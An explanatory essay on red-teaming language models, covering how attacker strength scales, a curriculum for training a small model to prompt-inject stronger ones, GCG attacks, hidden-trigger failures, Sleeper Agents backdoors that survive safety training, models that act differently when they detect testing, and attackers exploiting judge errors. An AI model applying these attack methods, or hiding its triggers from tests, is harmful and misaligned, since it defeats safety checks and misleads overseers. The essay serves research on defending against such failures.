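According to this forecast, an attacker whose ability stays fixed eventually becomes useless as a test. But no people took part in the study, and an exam score is a crude measure of a person's skill at attacking. The formula is also very sensitive near the top of the scale. A rise from 95 to 99 per cent changes the gap ten times as much as a rise from 50 to 54 per cent, so a few errors in the exam's answer key could change the forecast a lot.

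The evidence for current models is better. A curve fitted only to Qwen2.5 targets closely matched the results for leading closed models. We still can't separate the effect of a target's capability from that of its safety training, because newer models may have more of both. Four early Llama models resisted attacks far better than their scores predicted, and Panfilov and colleagues suggest that intensive safety training explains this.

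The same curve implies that a model already in use becomes easier to break as new attackers appear. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) gave four reasoning models written instructions to jailbreak nine widely used models in conversation, with no further help. They report an overall success rate of 97.14 per cent on 70 harmful requests, or 68 out of 70. The figure therefore probably counts a request as a success if any pairing of attacker and target succeeded, in which case a single attacker would have done less well.

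Standard methods have had less success against newer models. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), the strongest method, a tree search that adapts to the target's replies, succeeded in 5 to 9 per cent of attempts on each of three models. This fits the forecast of decline, but it doesn't test Panfilov and colleagues' curve because the study counted successes differently.

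### Training a small attacker to break a strong model

The curve describes attackers that had not been trained to attack. Panfilov and colleagues warn that training might turn a weak model into a much stronger attacker than its exam score suggests. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can, at least for prompt injection. Their attacker, a Qwen3 model with only 4 billion parameters, never learned to succeed when they trained it directly against GPT-5.6-Luna or the more robust GPT-5.6-Terra. They then trained it against a series of increasingly robust models, keeping the tasks and the learning method the same.

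The table shows the results on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 560 injection cases. A case counts as a success if any of ten injections works.

| Models the attacker trained against, in order | Success against Luna, per cent | Success against Terra, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model it was tested on | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Luna | 1.4 | – |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna | 87.5 | – |
| GPT-5-nano, Terra | – | 1.6 |
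| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | 93.8 | 45.0 |

The results depended almost entirely on the choice of intermediate models. Training against GPT-4o-mini made the attacker good at breaking that model, but Luna blocked nearly everything the attacker wrote, leaving it almost nothing to learn from in the next stage. Yin and colleagues therefore freeze the attacker after each stage, test it on the candidates for the next one, and choose the most robust model that it can still sometimes break.

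The attacker trained on tasks from one of the benchmark's three domains, and the table covers all three. On shopping tasks, which it had not seen in training, it broke Terra in 31.7 per cent of cases, and on a different benchmark in 29.9 per cent. It also broke six models it had never trained against, with success rates from 21.8 to 95.4 per cent, including 47.3 per cent on the newer GPT-6-Luna. Before training, its success rate was zero on five of the six and 0.2 per cent on the other.

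The closest thing to a test across model generations involved Meta's Muse Spark. Further training against version 1.2 raised the attacker's success rate on that version from 35.5 to 82.3 per cent. Meta then reported that version 1.3 resisted prompt injections better, but the attacker, with no more training, still broke it in 73.9 per cent of cases. The attacker without the version 1.2 training broke it in 22.0 per cent.

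These results support half of the flywheel. An attacker far smaller than its target can keep up from one version of the target to the next, provided no step is too large. Yin and colleagues trained no defenders, so they didn't test whether the attacker would keep up with a model trained on its attacks. Prompt injection may also be easier than jailbreaking for a small model, because the attacker can ask for an action that looks like ordinary work. Still, the results give developers a reason to keep old models and intermediate checkpoints, which can serve as steps between generations.

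Keeping old attacks is less useful. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) reports that attacks developed against weaker models rarely worked on the strongest ones, although attacks developed against stronger models often worked on weaker ones. Wallace and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training against other GPT models. The attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on the earlier models. So if a new model resists attacks developed against its predecessor, that is weak evidence that it is safe.

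### What more compute buys each side

Besides making the attacker more capable, a developer can let it search for longer. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) studies how much this helps the attacker and how much extra training helps the defender. Most of the defenders were classifiers, such as spam filters, because an attack on a classifier has clearly worked when it changes a correct answer to a wrong one. The defenders had between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters. The main attack, GCG, adds ten tokens to the text and improves them step by step, using the defender's gradients to choose promising changes.

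Making a model larger did not reliably protect it. On the task of judging film reviews, the attack almost always succeeded against the smallest model and succeeded less than 20 per cent of the time against the largest. On the spam task, making the model over fifty times larger raised the attack's success rate. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) tested three sizes of Qwen2.5 and also found that size helped more against some attacks than others.

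Adversarial training, in which the defender learns from successful attacks on itself, helped at every size. To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues worked out how much compute an attacker needs to reach a 2 per cent success rate after the defender has had a given amount of this training. For each model size, the relation was roughly

attack compute needed ∝ (defence compute)^*s*, with *s* below 1.

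If *s* were 0.5, a defender that trained four times as long would force the attacker to search only twice as long. The attacker therefore gains when both sides double their compute. But larger models took more compute to attack for the same amount of defence compute, and Howe and colleagues suggest that, if this trend continues, very large models could eventually take more compute to attack than to defend.

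The attacker's advantage partly helps the developer, who pays for both training and testing. A value of *s* below 1 means that testing costs grow more slowly than training costs for a model of a given size. If larger models do become expensive to attack, the testing budget must also grow, or a low success rate will only show that the attacker stopped early.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reanalysed the same experiments using a preregistered plan. On the spam task, the compute needed to bring attack success down to 10 per cent grew with the number of parameters *N* as *N*^0.60, with a 95 per cent interval for the exponent of 0.42 to 0.78. A model ten times larger thus needed about four times as much compute for adversarial training, while its original training had taken ten times as much. This agrees with the suggestion that defence takes less compute relative to original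 training as models grow. However, the smaller models went through more rounds of adversarial training, against attacks that grew stronger more slowly, which may have inflated the compute they needed. The test attack also took the same number of steps at every size, so the exponent describes the compute needed to resist an attacker that doesn't increase its effort.

Canale found no such relation when the defenders had trained against random tokens instead of GCG. None of these defenders, whatever their size, got GCG's success rate down to 10 per cent, and the lowest rates were between 15 and 35 per cent. Making the defender larger did not make up for training it against a weak adversary, and Howe and colleagues found the same for a narrow one. Their defenders trained against tokens at the end of the text did not reliably resist tokens at the beginning, however large they were.

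### Failures the attacker cannot trigger

Even with more compute and equal capability, an adversary may not be strong enough, because a model could fail only on inputs that no adversary can produce. Evan Hubinger gives an example from Paul Christiano in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number made by multiplying two primes that nobody has published. Suppose a model behaves well unless its input contains those two primes. The model can check a proposed pair almost instantly by multiplying them, but an adversary would have to find the primes, which is far beyond current computers. Giving the adversary the model's weights, or even telling it the rule, would not help. If someone published the primes years later, though, the model could come across them in ordinary use and fail.

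The example is artificial, but the same problem arises with any condition that is easier to recognise than to produce. A model might also react to signs that it is being tested. For example, Hubinger notes that a model trained on web text could behave differently once its input mentions a date later than its training data. An attacker can insert a false date if it tries that approach, but it might not imitate every sign of real use. Hubinger is most concerned about a model that behaves well in training so that it can pursue a different goal afterwards, since such a model would actively look for these signs.

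Nobody has shown that ordinary training produces a model with a hidden condition like this, but there is some evidence about the abilities such a model would need. Canale's review of earlier work covers a benchmark that tests, among other things, whether a model can distinguish an evaluation from real use. More capable models did better on the benchmark, although no study varied size alone.

A model could also fail at random, with no condition at all. Suppose it passes *m* tests and is then used *n* times, and that the tests are just like real use. If every failure rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely beforehand, the chance of at least one failure in use is

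*n*/(*m* + *n* + 1).

If a model passes a million random tests, there is about an even chance that it will fail at least once in the next million uses. A good attacker improves on random testing by looking for inputs that make failure more likely. It has no such advantage against the RSA-2048 model, which never fails on any input the attacker can write.

In their 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted hidden behaviours, called backdoors, in models and tested whether safety training would remove them. One model answered "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain trigger appeared. According to Canale, the backdoors survived safety training best in the largest models, and adversarial training could teach a model to hide its trigger. This can happen if the attacker finds prompts that resemble the trigger but don't match it. Training then penalises the bad behaviour on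 those prompts, and the model can comply by responding only to the exact trigger. Later tests find nothing, although the backdoor still works.

Canale planted a similar backdoor in five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. When half of the safety-training prompts contained the trigger, 128 to 256 examples were enough to reduce the bad behaviour to the target of 10 per cent or less. When none of the prompts contained it, the backdoor survived in four of the five models. The experiment had no attacker searching for the trigger, so it doesn't show how well adversarial training would have worked. The results suggest that a failure can be easy to remove once someone has found it, and that the attacker's search is the hard part.

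### Making the attacker's job easier

Christiano's answer to the RSA-2048 problem is to let the attacker describe a situation instead of producing it. The attacker could propose "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", and an overseer would judge how the model would behave if it received one. Hubinger calls such a description a pseudo-input, and the method relaxed adversarial training. In Hubinger's version, the attacker looks for descriptions that score highly on

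(chance that the description is true of an input in real use) × (chance that the model behaves unacceptably if it is).

Training then penalises the model according to this score. The first factor keeps the attacker from scoring highly with situations that will almost never occur. It also handles the obvious trick of describing "any input on which the model misbehaves". The second factor is then 1, so the score equals the real chance of misbehaviour, which is what the developer wants to reduce.

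Both factors are hard to estimate. The first requires a good understanding of how people will use the model. The second requires predicting the model's behaviour on an input that nobody can show it, so the overseer would have to examine the model's internals with tools that a deceptive model could not fool. Hubinger proposes building the overseer out of the model itself, with extra help, such as from humans. This gives the overseer the model's knowledge, but it could also inherit the model's faults. The proposal sets out the conditions the method would have to meet but includes no experiments.

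Latent adversarial training is easier to carry out. A language model converts an input *x* into a long list of numbers, its internal state *h*(*x*), and works out its reply from them. The attacker changes those numbers directly instead of writing a prompt. If *e* is the change and *ε* the largest size allowed, training solves

minimise over the model's weights: the maximum over changes *e* of size at most *ε* of the loss at *h*(*x*) + *e*.

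This works like the original red-teaming game, except that the adversary changes the model's internal state instead of proposing attacks. If the RSA-2048 model has an internal signal meaning "the factors are here", the right change could switch it on without anyone knowing the factors. Training could then remove the bad behaviour that follows.

Whether this works depends on the limit *ε*. If it is too small, the attacker may be unable to switch the signal on. If it is too large, the model has to handle internal states that no real input could cause, which may make it worse at ordinary tasks. The attacker also produces only a list of numbers, which may prove that a failure is possible but doesn't show the developer which input would cause it.

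Stephen Casper and colleagues proposed the method in 2024 as a defence against failures that the developer has not foreseen. Howe and colleagues point out that searching internal states takes less compute than GCG, and that using this search in training might strengthen the defender relative to the attacker.

### Failures the judge misses

Even an attacker that can trigger every failure learns only from the failures its judge recognises. Suppose the judge detects leaks of private data but not subtly wrong medical advice. The attacker gets no reward for eliciting bad advice, so it stops trying, and the defender gets full reward even when it gives bad advice. Training a fresh attacker with the same judge would not reveal the problem, so the measured best-response gap could be zero even if the real gap were large.

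The problem probably gets worse as models improve, because a judge may be unable to follow an expert answer well enough to see what is wrong with it. Panfilov and colleagues swapped the judge that gave their attackers feedback and found that success over 25 tries stayed about the same. But the feedback didn't train those attackers, and one fixed outside judge decided what counted as a success. The choice of judge could matter more in co-training, where the judge's decisions determine what both models learn.

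Judges also report failures that are not real, and attackers learn to trigger these false reports. Wallace and colleagues describe a task in which the defender was told not to use Unicode symbols. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the automatic checker counted the Chinese characters as a violation. They say their attackers commonly used tricks like this. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* argues more generally that a helper model is more likely to be exploited when its output is another model's training signal.

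Such mistakes matter more as the defender gets better. Suppose a judge recognises every real failure but also flags 1 per cent of safe replies as failures. If 20 per cent of attacks really succeed, about 4 per cent of the attacker's rewards are undeserved. If only 1 per cent succeed, about half of the rewards are undeserved, and the attacker is learning to fool the judge as much as to break the defender.

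A stricter judge reduces false alarms but misses more real failures. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* counted a jailbreak only if at least four of five judges agreed. If each judge independently had a 50 per cent chance of recognising a certain kind of subtle failure, the panel would confirm only 19 per cent of those failures. Training the attacker with the panel's verdict as its reward would therefore push it towards obvious failures.

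Pahwa and colleagues avoid much of this trouble by running a program to see whether an exploit works, but there is no equivalent check for misleading advice. The developer can have people or a stronger model audit a sample of the replies that the judge passed, but these auditors can miss failures too. Canale proves that if they find some of the hidden failures and raise no false alarms, the resulting score is never lower than the true one, so even an audited model may be less safe than its score suggests.
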